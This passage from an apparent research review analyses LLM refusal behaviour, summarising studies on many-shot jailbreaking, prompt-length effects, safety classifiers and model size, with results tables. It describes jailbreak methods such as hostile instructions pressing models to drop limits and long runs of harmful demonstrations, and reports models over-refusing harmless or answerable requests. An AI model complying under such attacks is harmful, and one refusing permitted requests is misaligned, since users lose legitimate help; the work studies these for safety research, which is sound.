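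Meanwhile, the models refused more harmless requests. On everyday questions, the rate of full refusals rose by between 0.4 and 2.7 percentage points in Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen. On harmless questions containing alarming words, it rose from 6.8% to 11.7% in DeepSeek and from 0.8% to 3.6% in Phi, but fell from 8.0% to 6.4% in Qwen. So when nobody is attacking the model, the defence has a small drawback and no consistent benefit.

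How often a model refuses harmless requests depends partly on how the refusals in its examples are worded. *Refuse without Refusal* tested Llama-3.1-8B, in its version without chat training, with five demonstrations, two of them about safety. The model answered 52% of one set of harmless requests that look harmful when the safety demonstrations contained a stock refusal followed by reasons, and 81% when they contained only the reasons. Removing the stock refusal also raised compliance with harmful requests, from 4% to 6% on one set and from 3% to 6% on another. For Mistral, removing it raised the share of harmless requests answered from 49% to 72%.

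A stock refusal is the same for every request, so it mostly teaches the model to refuse. A refusal that gives a reason has to mention what is wrong with the particular request, which the model can then compare with the next request.

Safety demonstrations can also make a model slightly worse at ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that adding eight safe examples to every prompt lowered the average benchmark scores of three Qwen3-VL models by 1.7 to 3.1 points. They therefore used a separate detector to estimate how risky each prompt was. The system added examples only when the risk was uncertain, left clearly harmless prompts unchanged and could refuse clearly harmful ones.

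On the 8B model, this reduced the success rate of one image-based attack from 57.7% to 25.6%, compared with 38.1% when the system always added examples. It also recovered most of the lost performance. Some of the improvement probably comes from the outright refusals, which don't depend on the model learning from the examples.

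## Is it the number of examples or the length of the prompt?

A prompt with 256 examples is far longer than one with five, so if refusal changes as researchers add examples, the cause may be the extra text rather than what the model learns from the examples. Adding examples also makes the prompt more repetitive and puts more text between the opening instructions and the final request, so a model may fail to follow instructions that it would follow in a short conversation.

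### How to separate count from length

Suppose a prompt has I tokens of instructions, n examples of t tokens each and a request of q tokens. Its total length is

T = I + n × t + q

Most experiments add examples without changing the length of each one, so the prompt gets longer too. To keep the prompt length fixed, researchers can shorten the examples as they add more. For instance, 8 examples of 1,000 tokens and 128 examples of about 60 tokens both come to roughly 8,000 tokens. To lengthen the prompt without adding new examples, they can use longer examples, repeat the existing ones or add unrelated text.

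Each method of separating the number of examples from prompt length also changes something else. Shortening examples removes information, repeating them adds redundancy, and adding unrelated text can distract the model. A result is more convincing when several methods produce it.

Researchers have used both designs on tasks unrelated to refusal. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions using a set of documents. They kept the prompt's length and the position of the relevant information constant, and found that models performed worse as the number of documents rose, so count alone can lower performance.

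In an experiment reported in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), a longer prompt improved GPT-3's accuracy at completing passages of text only when the added text was new. Duplicating five short examples did not improve accuracy. Replacing them with five long examples closed about 56% of the accuracy gap between five short examples and ten different short ones.

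### Attack success that falls and then returns

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used both designs in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, a study of many-shot jailbreaking in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They tested Llama-3.1, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on 50 harmful requests, chosen because several models had refused them without examples. Each prompt opened with either an ordinary instruction to be helpful or one of two instructions that pressed the model to drop its limits.

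The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer under one of the two hostile instructions.

| Harmful demonstrations | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 36 | 10 | 49 | 6 | 70 | 26 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 57 | 2 |
| 256 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 512 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 87 | 14 | 4 |

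For the 70B Llama, attack success rose from 3% to 49% with two demonstrations, fell to zero with 16, and reached 88% with 512, which nearly fill the longest prompt the model accepts. Adding examples can therefore appear to protect this model or make it more vulnerable, depending on which counts are compared.

Size alone doesn't predict what happens near the limit. The 3B and 8B Llamas show the early rise and the fall but no rebound, which fits the pattern of larger models being more vulnerable. The Qwen models show the reverse, with a large rebound at 7B and almost none at 72B.

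With the ordinary instruction, the 70B Llama had no early peak. It gave harmful answers to at most 6% of the requests with up to 256 demonstrations, and to 78% with 512. The early peak therefore depends on the hostile instruction, but the rebound doesn't.

With only 50 requests, a rate of 49% has a sampling margin of about 14 points either way. The published error bars are much narrower, but they show only how results varied when the researchers reshuffled the demonstrations. Neither kind of error is large enough to explain the swings in the 70B model.

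These results look very different from the smooth power law that Anil and colleagues found, partly because their curve tracked the probability of one chosen reply rather than the share of harmful answers. Kim and colleagues computed a similar measure for Llama-3.1-8B. It improved steadily for the attacker as they added demonstrations, while the share of harmful answers stayed near zero. A long prompt tends to make any later text easier to predict, so this measure can change without any change in the model's behavior.

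### The same length with different numbers of examples

Kim and colleagues built three sets of harmful demonstrations to separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length. Each set filled about 128,000 tokens, one with 128 long demonstrations, one with 512 medium ones and one with 2,048 short ones. The next table lists their results for the 70B Llama by approximate prompt length, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

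| Prompt length in tokens | Long (about 1,000 tokens each) | Medium (about 250) | Short (about 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 61% (2) | 4% (8) | 62% (32) |
| 8,000 | 6% (8) | 2% (32) | 68% (128) |
| 32,000 | 2% (32) | 4% (128) | 23% (512) |
| 128,000 | 88% (128) | 85% (512) | 80% (2,048) |

Kim and colleagues conclude that length matters more than the number of examples, and the bottom row supports this. At 128,000 tokens, 16 times as many examples made little difference. With the number of examples held at 128, attack success varied greatly with length, from 68% at 8,000 tokens to 4% at 32,000 and 88% at 128,000.

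The other rows fit the conclusion less well. At 8,000 tokens, attack success was 2% with 32 demonstrations and 68% with 128. Kim and colleagues say that the number of demonstrations affects only when the fall begins, but the difference at this length is 66 points. Some of that difference may come from the content, because the short demonstrations are different questions with briefer answers. The lengths in the last column are also uncertain, because the paper's statistics describe that set as 1,024 demonstrations of about 123 tokens each, while its results are reported for 2,048.

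Better evidence for length comes from prompts without demonstrations. When unrelated essays filled the prompt, attacks on the 70B model succeeded 3% of the time at about 500 tokens, 91% at 8,000 and 15% at 128,000. There was no behaviour to copy, so learning from demonstrations can't explain the rise or the fall. But the kind of text still mattered. When the filler was meaningless, attacks succeeded 56% of the time at 8,000 tokens and 95% at 128,000.

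Dai and Patel's experiments are another reason not to attribute everything to length. They trimmed one set of harmless demonstrations to about the length of the harmful ones. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the share that was harmful still affected compliance in three of their four models. The content of demonstrations can therefore matter even when their number and length stay about the same.

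### Was the fall a refusal?

Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label each reply as safe or harmful. Replies that misread the request also count as safe, so the fall in harmful replies from 49% to zero may not reflect a rise in refusals. The researchers compare the fall to the general loss of ability that models show in long prompts. If that is the cause, the fall reflects failures to answer rather than refusals.

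Prompt length seems unlikely to explain the first part of the fall. Eight medium demonstrations take up about 2,000 tokens, which is very little for a model that accepts 128,000. At that length, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 4% of requests after harmful demonstrations but to about 90% after harmless ones of similar size. A model that could no longer process the prompt properly should have done badly in both cases. More plausibly, the harmful demonstrations triggered refusals, especially as Meta trained Llama 3 to resist them.

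The later part of the fall is harder to interpret. After harmless demonstrations, the 70B model's attack success also declined, to 33% with 64 demonstrations and zero with 256, before returning to 33% with 512. These prompts contained no harmful demonstrations for the model to recognise. It might have refused or lost track of the request.

The measurement of the rebound may also be unreliable, because the judge's instructions treat agreement with the request as a strong sign of harm. The judge, GPT-4o, may therefore have counted some replies as harmful that agreed but contained nothing useful. It was 96% accurate when the researchers tested it, but they used 500 samples from existing datasets, not replies to 128,000-token prompts.

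Comparing the 8B Llama before and after instruction tuning shows why counting harmful answers is a poor way to measure refusal. The untuned model gave more harmful answers after harmful demonstrations than after harmless ones. Tuning reduced harmful answers after harmful demonstrations and increased them after harmless ones. Kim and colleagues describe the untuned model as having a robust defence against harmless content, but it hadn't been trained to refuse. It may just have been imitating the harmless demonstrations.

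### Why harmless examples gave opposite results

In the tuned 8B Llama, attack success rose from 2% with no demonstrations to 22% with eight harmless ones. In contrast, Dai and Patel found that harmless demonstrations made the same model comply less, though the two studies differ in at least eight ways.

| | Kim and colleagues | Dai and Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Opening instruction | Presses the model to drop its limits | None described |
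| Test requests | 50 that models had refused | 1,404, not selected by refusal |
| Rate without demonstrations | 2% harmful answers | 33.8% compliance |
| Harmless demonstrations | On their own | Placed before 8, 16 or 32 harmful ones |
| Format | Labelled questions and answers | Earlier turns of the chat |
| Counted as a success | A harmful answer | Anything except a refusal |
| Size of demonstrations | About 250 tokens on average | At most 2,000 characters |
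| Randomness of replies (temperature) | 0 | 0.7 |

The starting rates explain part of the difference between the results. A model that initially gave harmful answers to 2% of requests could hardly improve, so any visible change had to be an increase. The results also differ less as the prompt gets longer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, attack success came back down with more than eight harmless demonstrations, reaching zero at 128.

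The opening instruction is probably the most important difference. Harmless demonstrations may reinforce whatever character the prompt has already given the assistant, which is ordinary and careful in one study and unrestrained in the other. Nobody has tested this. Kim and colleagues could do so by putting the same harmless demonstrations after their ordinary instruction and counting refusals. Dai and Patel ran some prompts with only harmless demonstrations, which would be the closest match, but they show those results only in a chart.

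### Refusals that change with padding alone

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured refusals directly in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a search engine. The tasks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts, and the researchers lengthened the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In the main tests, the padding was a string of random tokens placed after the task, so it contained no examples.

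GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the prompt grew. According to the paper's abstract, Grok's rate fell to about 10%, but according to the main text it halved, which would make it about 40%. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at first, then more as the prompt approached the model's context limit. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

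Grok's fall in refusals didn't make it more dangerous here, because it also became much worse at harmful tasks. Its performance on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its performance also declined generally, with its score on harmless tasks falling from 80% to 40%.

Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Random tokens contain no information about the user's intentions, so adding 200,000 of them to a prompt provides no further evidence of harm. Other explanations are possible, since the services that provided access to the models may have applied their own filters, and GPT-4.1-nano judged its own refusals.

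The type and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was coherent text than when it was random, and completed the fewest when the padding consisted of other tasks. Performance declined more slowly for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok when the padding came before the task, which kept the task close to the point where the model started work. The distance between the instructions and that point therefore seems to matter in addition to the prompt's length.

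The largest increase in refusals comes from questions unrelated to harm. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave models an invented reference book about star systems, guilds and creatures, then asked questions that contained a false statement. For example, a question might give the wrong width for a star and ask the model to confirm it. The model could correct the error, agree with it or decline to answer.

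| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14.2% | 70.4% | 89.6% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |

These rates show how often the models declined, typically by replying that they had insufficient information. The refusals were unrelated to safety, because information such as the width of an imaginary star can't be misused. The models rarely agreed with the false statements at any prompt length.

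Failure to find the facts doesn't fully explain Claude Haiku's refusals. At 128,000 tokens, it answered 82% to 87% of direct questions correctly in three of the four text formats tested. In those three formats, it declined an average of at least about 86% of false-premise questions, a minimum calculated by assuming it declined all of them in the fourth. Eliav speculates that models are more likely to decline when unsure because developers have trained them to avoid confident mistakes, but didn't test this.

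Refusals also rose when Eliav asked the same 20 questions at every length, so harder questions can't be the reason. But the experiment doesn't separate the number of entries from the length of the prompt, because the book grows from 34 entries in its shortest version to 2,194 in its 128,000-token version. Some of the increase could come from having a larger number of similar entries to confuse, as we would expect from the results of Levy and colleagues.

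### Could length explain the Gemma result?

The experiment by Yona and colleagues used at most about 30 short context sentences. If a sentence averages 15 tokens, 28 of them take up about 420 tokens, which is roughly 1% of the 1B Gemma model's context window and 0.3% of the 27B model's.

The effects of padding appeared at much greater lengths. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals began to climb only after at least 10,000 tokens, and Claude Haiku declined none of the false-premise questions at 2,000. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, about 500 tokens of unrelated text did little to any Llama model, although most of the models gave so few harmful answers to begin with that a further drop would have been hard to see. Qwen2.5-14B had more room to fall. It gave harmful answers to about 35% of requests with no added text, 28% with essays and 36% with meaningless filler. (The 500 tokens may include the opening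 instruction, in which case the amount of added text was smaller still.)

So prompt length alone is a poor explanation for the extra refusals in the larger Gemma models. The same length would also have to affect the 27B model much more than the small ones, and the Llama and Qwen results give no reason to expect that.

Two other changes that come with a longer prompt are harder to dismiss. The request makes up a smaller share of the prompt. If it is as long as one context sentence, its share falls from half with one sentence to about 3% with 28. Each added sentence also repeats the same disguised word. No experiment has measured how either change affects refusal in prompts this short, and the scaling experiment does not control for either.

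A control could keep the total at 28 sentences and vary how many give evidence about the request, with neutral sentences making up the rest. If the 27B Gemma refused more as the evidence increased, length could not be the cause. If it refused just as often with one informative sentence as with 28, the extra refusals would have little to do with working out what the user wanted.

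## Do larger models detect malicious intent more reliably?

To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model has to understand the request, classify it as harmful and act on that judgement. Larger models are clearly better at understanding. They are often better at classifying too, although the improvement is uneven and training can make up for a lack of size. Refusal doesn't consistently increase with size, and the larger Gemma 3 models give more unsafe answers to undisguised requests than the smaller ones.

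Improving at one of these abilities can make a model give more harmful answers. Let u be the share of harmful requests that a model understands, c the share of those that it classifies as harmful, and a the share of those that it then refuses. If it never refuses for any other reason,

refusals = u × c × a

harmful answers = u × (1 − c × a)

Suppose a small model has u = 0.4, c = 0.6 and a = 0.9. It refuses 22% of the requests and gives harmful answers to 18%. A large model with u = 0.95, c = 0.8 and a = 0.9 refuses 68% and gives harmful answers to 27%. The large model understands and classifies requests better, and is just as likely to act on what it recognises, but it gives harmful answers more often.

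### Understanding the request

The best evidence that understanding grows with size is the experiment with disguised requests, in which the smallest Gemma models mostly took the disguised word literally. A test of factual knowledge also supports this. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) asked models questions based on Wikipedia. The 1B Gemma 3 gave a correct answer or declined to answer 46.4% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the 27B version. A model that knows little about a subject will struggle to recognise a hint about it, although knowing facts isn't the same as understanding a request.

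However, larger models don't always understand requests better than smaller ones. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, asked seven models whether they could answer questions about particular political topics. Llama-3.1-8B gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies 87% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B never did. But OLMo 7B, the smallest of the seven, did so only 14% of the time.

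### Classifying content as harmful

Researchers can test classification separately by asking a model to label a text. Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025), in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, did this with four Llama 3 models. They took posts in which people described stress, depression and similar problems, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one as a hopeful version, a distressed but not explicit version, and a version containing explicit harm such as violence, drug use or self-harm. The models had to label each text as safe, borderline or unsafe and, in a second task, name the type of harm. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with the second task limited to the three types of harm with the most data.

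| Model | Safe, borderline or unsafe: no examples | With nine examples | Type of harm: no examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 49.5 | 80.3 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| 3B | 50.9 | 78.0 | 48.0 | 64.7 |
| 8B | 48.7 | 80.6 | 51.0 | 75.7 |
| 70B | 66.1 | 87.4 | 65.9 | 83.9 |

On the first task, only the 70B model stands out. The other three score within three points of one another, with or without examples. On the second task, accuracy rises with each increase in model size. The 1B model's 33.3% probably reflects no skill, because it labelled every self-harm post correctly and every other post wrongly, as it would if it gave the same answer each time.

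On the first task, examples helped the small models at least as much as the large one, multiplying the odds of a correct label by about 4.2 for the 1B model and 3.6 for the 70B model. The threshold account of the Gemma results assumes that larger models learn more from each context sentence, which these results don't support. But these examples taught the models how to use three labels, which is different from teaching them what a disguised word means.

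Training mattered more than size. After Pinzuti and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model on the second task, it averaged 86% accuracy, slightly above the 70B model's score with examples. The test posts came from the same dataset as the training posts, so the result may not hold for other text. The texts are also a poor test of malicious intent, since someone who writes about self-harm is usually in distress rather than planning to hurt others.

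Results for toxic language depend on the model family. *Learning from Disagreement* (Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on sexist and non-sexist posts. It scored them by macro-F1, which averages performance on the two types of post and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The 20 in-context examples were posts on which human annotators had partly disagreed, in shuffled order.

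| | 3B | 7B or 8B | 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no examples | 0.457 | 0.477 | 0.672 |
| Llama 3, 20 examples | 0.606 | 0.641 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5, no examples | 0.423 | 0.503 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5, 20 examples | 0.654 | 0.719 | 0.652 |

Llama improved with size, mostly between 8B and 70B, but the 72B Qwen did no better than the 7B one. On two hate speech datasets, the 7B Qwen scored highest of the six models. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco also found that much smaller models trained for the task often outperformed all six.

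The prompts in that study described the models as experts in content moderation, to discourage them from refusing to apply labels. Some models do refuse such tasks. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tried using Gemma 2 models to label other models' replies, but the Gemma models refused whenever a reply contained illicit material. Nobody had asked them to do harm, so they were responding to the content rather than to anyone's intent.

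### Why some smaller safety classifiers scored higher

Companies often use dedicated classifiers to block harmful prompts before they reach the main model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of these classifiers on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. In two of the three families with more than one size, the smaller version was more accurate. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% at 2B and 54.7% at 9B, and LlamaGuard-3 scored 59.9% at 1B and 48.4% at 8B. In the third family, IBM's Granite Guardian, the larger version was more accurate, with 55.5% at 5B and 81.0% at 8B, although those two models come from different releases.

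Young suggests that larger classifiers may memorise familiar benchmark prompts instead of learning what makes a prompt harmful. The separate results for harmful and harmless prompts suggest a simpler explanation, at least for LlamaGuard.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 44.9% | 5.7% | 62.4% | 1.45 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2% | 4.1% | 54.7% | 1.28 |
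| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 57.6% | 35.9% | 59.9% | 0.55 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 48.4% | 1.15 |

The 1B LlamaGuard blocks more harmful and harmless prompts than the 8B version, including over a third of the harmless ones. (That figure may include a few replies that Young's software couldn't parse as a verdict.) Blocking more prompts raises accuracy on this test because almost two thirds of them are harmful. If only a tenth were harmful, the same blocking rates would give the 1B version an accuracy of 63% and the 8B version 90%.

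The last column corrects for how freely a classifier blocks. It is a measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(share of harmful prompts blocked) − z(share of harmless prompts blocked)

where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. A classifier that can't tell harmful from harmless prompts has a d′ of 0. By this measure, the 8B LlamaGuard separates them about twice as well as the 1B version, although it needs much stronger evidence before it blocks anything. The smaller ShieldGemma keeps a slight lead, but a change in the prompt template moved its accuracy anywhere between 48.6% and 69.3%, so a lead of eight points in accuracy may not mean much.

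*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) gives another reason not to prefer small classifiers. Wording that resembles a refusal misled the smaller version more often than the larger one in three classifier families, including LlamaGuard-3.

### Unsafe answers across the Gemma 3 sizes

Deniz and colleagues also measured how models respond to harmful requests. A language model wrote the prompts from records of real AI incidents and from older collections of attack prompts. The researchers kept 1,768 difficult prompts that best separated one model from another. A second model judged whether each reply was safe, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with both human annotators 93.5% of the time.

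Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of the prompts at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. The difference between the two largest models is small enough to be chance, but the rise from 1B to 12B isn't. On an older set of fixed tests, the 1B and 27B models had differed by only 1.1 points. (The percentages for individual types of harm suggest that the Gemma 3 models received a different selection of prompts from the other models in the study, so comparing them with other families is risky.)

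Deniz and colleagues read replies to a separate set of attack prompts and found that the larger model often began with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full. In terms of the three abilities, the model apparently classified the request as harmful but failed to act on that classification. But the warning might also be stock phrasing that certain topics trigger. The researchers don't report how often the warnings appeared, so we can't tell how much of the rise they explain.

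In two printed pairs of replies, the 1B model avoided harm in different ways. It refused one request outright on ethical grounds. In the other, a user wanted help getting a post past moderators. The 1B model offered general advice on phrasing that contained no real methods of evasion, while the 27B model gave specific methods. The 1B model's reply to that request counts as safe, even though it was an attempt to help.

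The larger model was also more willing to answer harmless questions. On 684 harmless prompts that touched on sensitive subjects, the 1B model declined about 25 and the 27B model about 2. If we treat every safe reply to a harmful prompt as a refusal, d′ is about 3.3 for the 1B model and 3.8 for the 27B model. The second figure is only a rough guide, because it depends heavily on those two refusals and some safe replies weren't refusals. Still, it suggests that the 27B model could be just as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones but need more evidence before it refuses.

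These results make it unlikely that the larger Gemma models refused more after many context sentences because they are stricter in general, since they seem to be more lenient on undisguised requests. Something about the long run of sentences must have increased their refusals, whether it was the evidence of harm or one of the other possible causes.

### Safety through lack of ability

A model that can't write working malware scores as safer on tests that count harmful answers, however willing it is to help. The effect is stronger when the judge also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, as the StrongREJECT rubric does.

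An experiment on scam websites shows how this can happen without any refusals. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) collected 1,377 ordinary programming requests that had led four models to write code containing the address of a malicious site. The users want nothing harmful, but the models picked up the malicious addresses in training. The researchers gave the same requests to three Gemma 3 models.

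| | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a malicious address, all requests | 34.86% | 41.61% | 41.18% |
| Requests that mention a scam site | 45.61% | 45.91% | 45.61% |
| Requests that don't mention one | 31.30% | 40.19% | 39.71% |
| Outputs with any web address | 1,160 | 1,269 | 1,232 |
| Average lines of code, excluding comments | 70 | 87 | 83 |

The 4B model completed all but one of the requests, so refusal doesn't explain why it looks safest. Chen, Saba and colleagues think it probably did less harm because it did less of the task. Its programs were shorter and contained fewer web addresses of any kind. Among outputs with an address, 41% were malicious for the 4B model, compared with about 45% and 46% for the other two, so having fewer addresses accounts for part of the gap in harm.

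Splitting the requests by type supports their interpretation. When the request mentioned a scam site, the three models were almost equally likely to produce a malicious address. The 4B model produced fewer malicious addresses than the other two only when the request didn't mention a scam site and the model had to supply an address itself, most likely because it had memorised fewer malicious addresses.

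Because the requests were innocent, this experiment can't measure how well a model detects malicious intent. It does show that weaker ability alone can lower harmful output by six or seven points. Unsafe answers rise by about nine points from the 1B to the 12B Gemma, and Deniz and colleagues didn't test how much of that rise came from ability.

### Size and refusal in other models

Al-Kaswan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by scoring how willing a model was to help rather than how good its help was, so broken code counted the same as working code. They gave 70 models 509 harmful software requests, on subjects such as malware and copyright infringement, and sorted the replies into refusals, harmless information, harmful answers with a warning and harmful answers without one.

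Among the models whose size was public, size had a correlation of −0.27 with harmful answers given without a warning and +0.21 with refusals. Larger models were therefore somewhat safer, but size accounts for only about 7% of the variation in these harmful answers and 4% in refusals. The choice of models may explain part of this relationship, because the 70 models included several that other developers had retrained not to refuse. Many of these had between 7 and 34 billion parameters, and they gave some of the highest shares of harmful answers. Including them would produce a negative correlation between size and harmful answers even if size had no effect.

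The pattern was less clear within model families. In a ranking of models by how rarely they gave harmful answers without a warning, Llama 3.1 405B came 15th, the 8B version 22nd and the 70B version 30th. Qwen2 72B came 16th and the 7B version 31st.

Other results for Llama 3 are just as mixed. In tests by Deniz and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 48.3% of the prompts, the highest rate of the 24 models. The 8B model's rate was about 15% lower, but the rate didn't keep falling in the 3B and 1B models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that among 46 open-weight models, larger ones tended to break safety rules less often (rank correlation −0.357), but Llama models still broke them often at 70B.

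The smallest Llama model may also be less safe than the larger ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sent models 313 harmful requests and took one reply to each. Llama-3.2-1B was the only model that gave harmful answers to 1.6% or more of the requests. In the Gemma 3 family, by contrast, the 1B model was the safest, though on different prompts. When the paper sampled many replies per request, every model gave harmful answers to more of the requests, and the ranking of the models could change. Studies that take a single reply per request could therefore rank the model sizes in the wrong order.

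Yadav and colleagues found no effect of parameter count on how often models refuse politically sensitive requests. They used 3,600 prompts based on censored tweets and on topics that are sensitive in China. They tested only seven models from different developers, including GPT-4o, whose size is secret, so they could have missed a moderate effect. But in the one comparison between sizes of Llama 3, the 8B model refused 63% of the prompts and the 70B model refused 32.5%.

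Refusing less may be an improvement here, since a question about a protest movement isn't malicious. When Yadav and colleagues reduced the prompts to a neutral question about the same topics, the 70B Llama refused 0.9% of them. They report 26.7% for the 8B model, but that figure leaves out its many nonsensical replies. The 8B model refused about 3.5% of all the prompts.

Tests of newer models don't settle the question. Deniz and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models released in 2026, and unsafe answers were almost equally rare at every size: 1.4% at 4B, 1.3% at 9B, 0.9% at 27B and 1.1% for a 122B model that uses 10B parameters at a time. Rates this low leave little room for size to make a difference. The Qwen models were also overcautious, declining between 16% and 22% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Results for two OpenAI models in the same tests do support the idea that larger models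 are safer. The 20B model gave unsafe answers to 2.9% of the prompts, and the 120B model to 0.6%.

### Is it size or training?

Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that differences between developers might explain their correlation between model size and safety, because organisations that can afford to train very large models can also afford more safety work. Comparing models of different sizes within a family removes these differences, and the advantage of larger models is least consistent in those comparisons.

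Two studies from 2026 disagree about how much a model's family matters. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that refusal and compliance vary less within families than between them, even across several generations and sizes, which suggests that safety training matters more than scale. But the differences between families weren't statistically significant, because the comparison included only a few generations of each. The study of robotic health attendants found that family explained almost none of the remaining variation after accounting for size and release date. It included only four families, so that result is tentative too.

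Models within a family can also differ in training. Meta used a larger share of safety data for the 8B Llama 3, which could hide a real advantage of larger models. If Meta overcompensated, the extra safety data could instead make smaller models appear better. Overcompensation might also explain why the 8B Llama refused so many political questions.

Whether size helps may also depend on the type of training. Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe a study by Ganguli and colleagues in which 324 people tried to make chat models misbehave. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to mislead as they grew, but models made safer by other methods did not.
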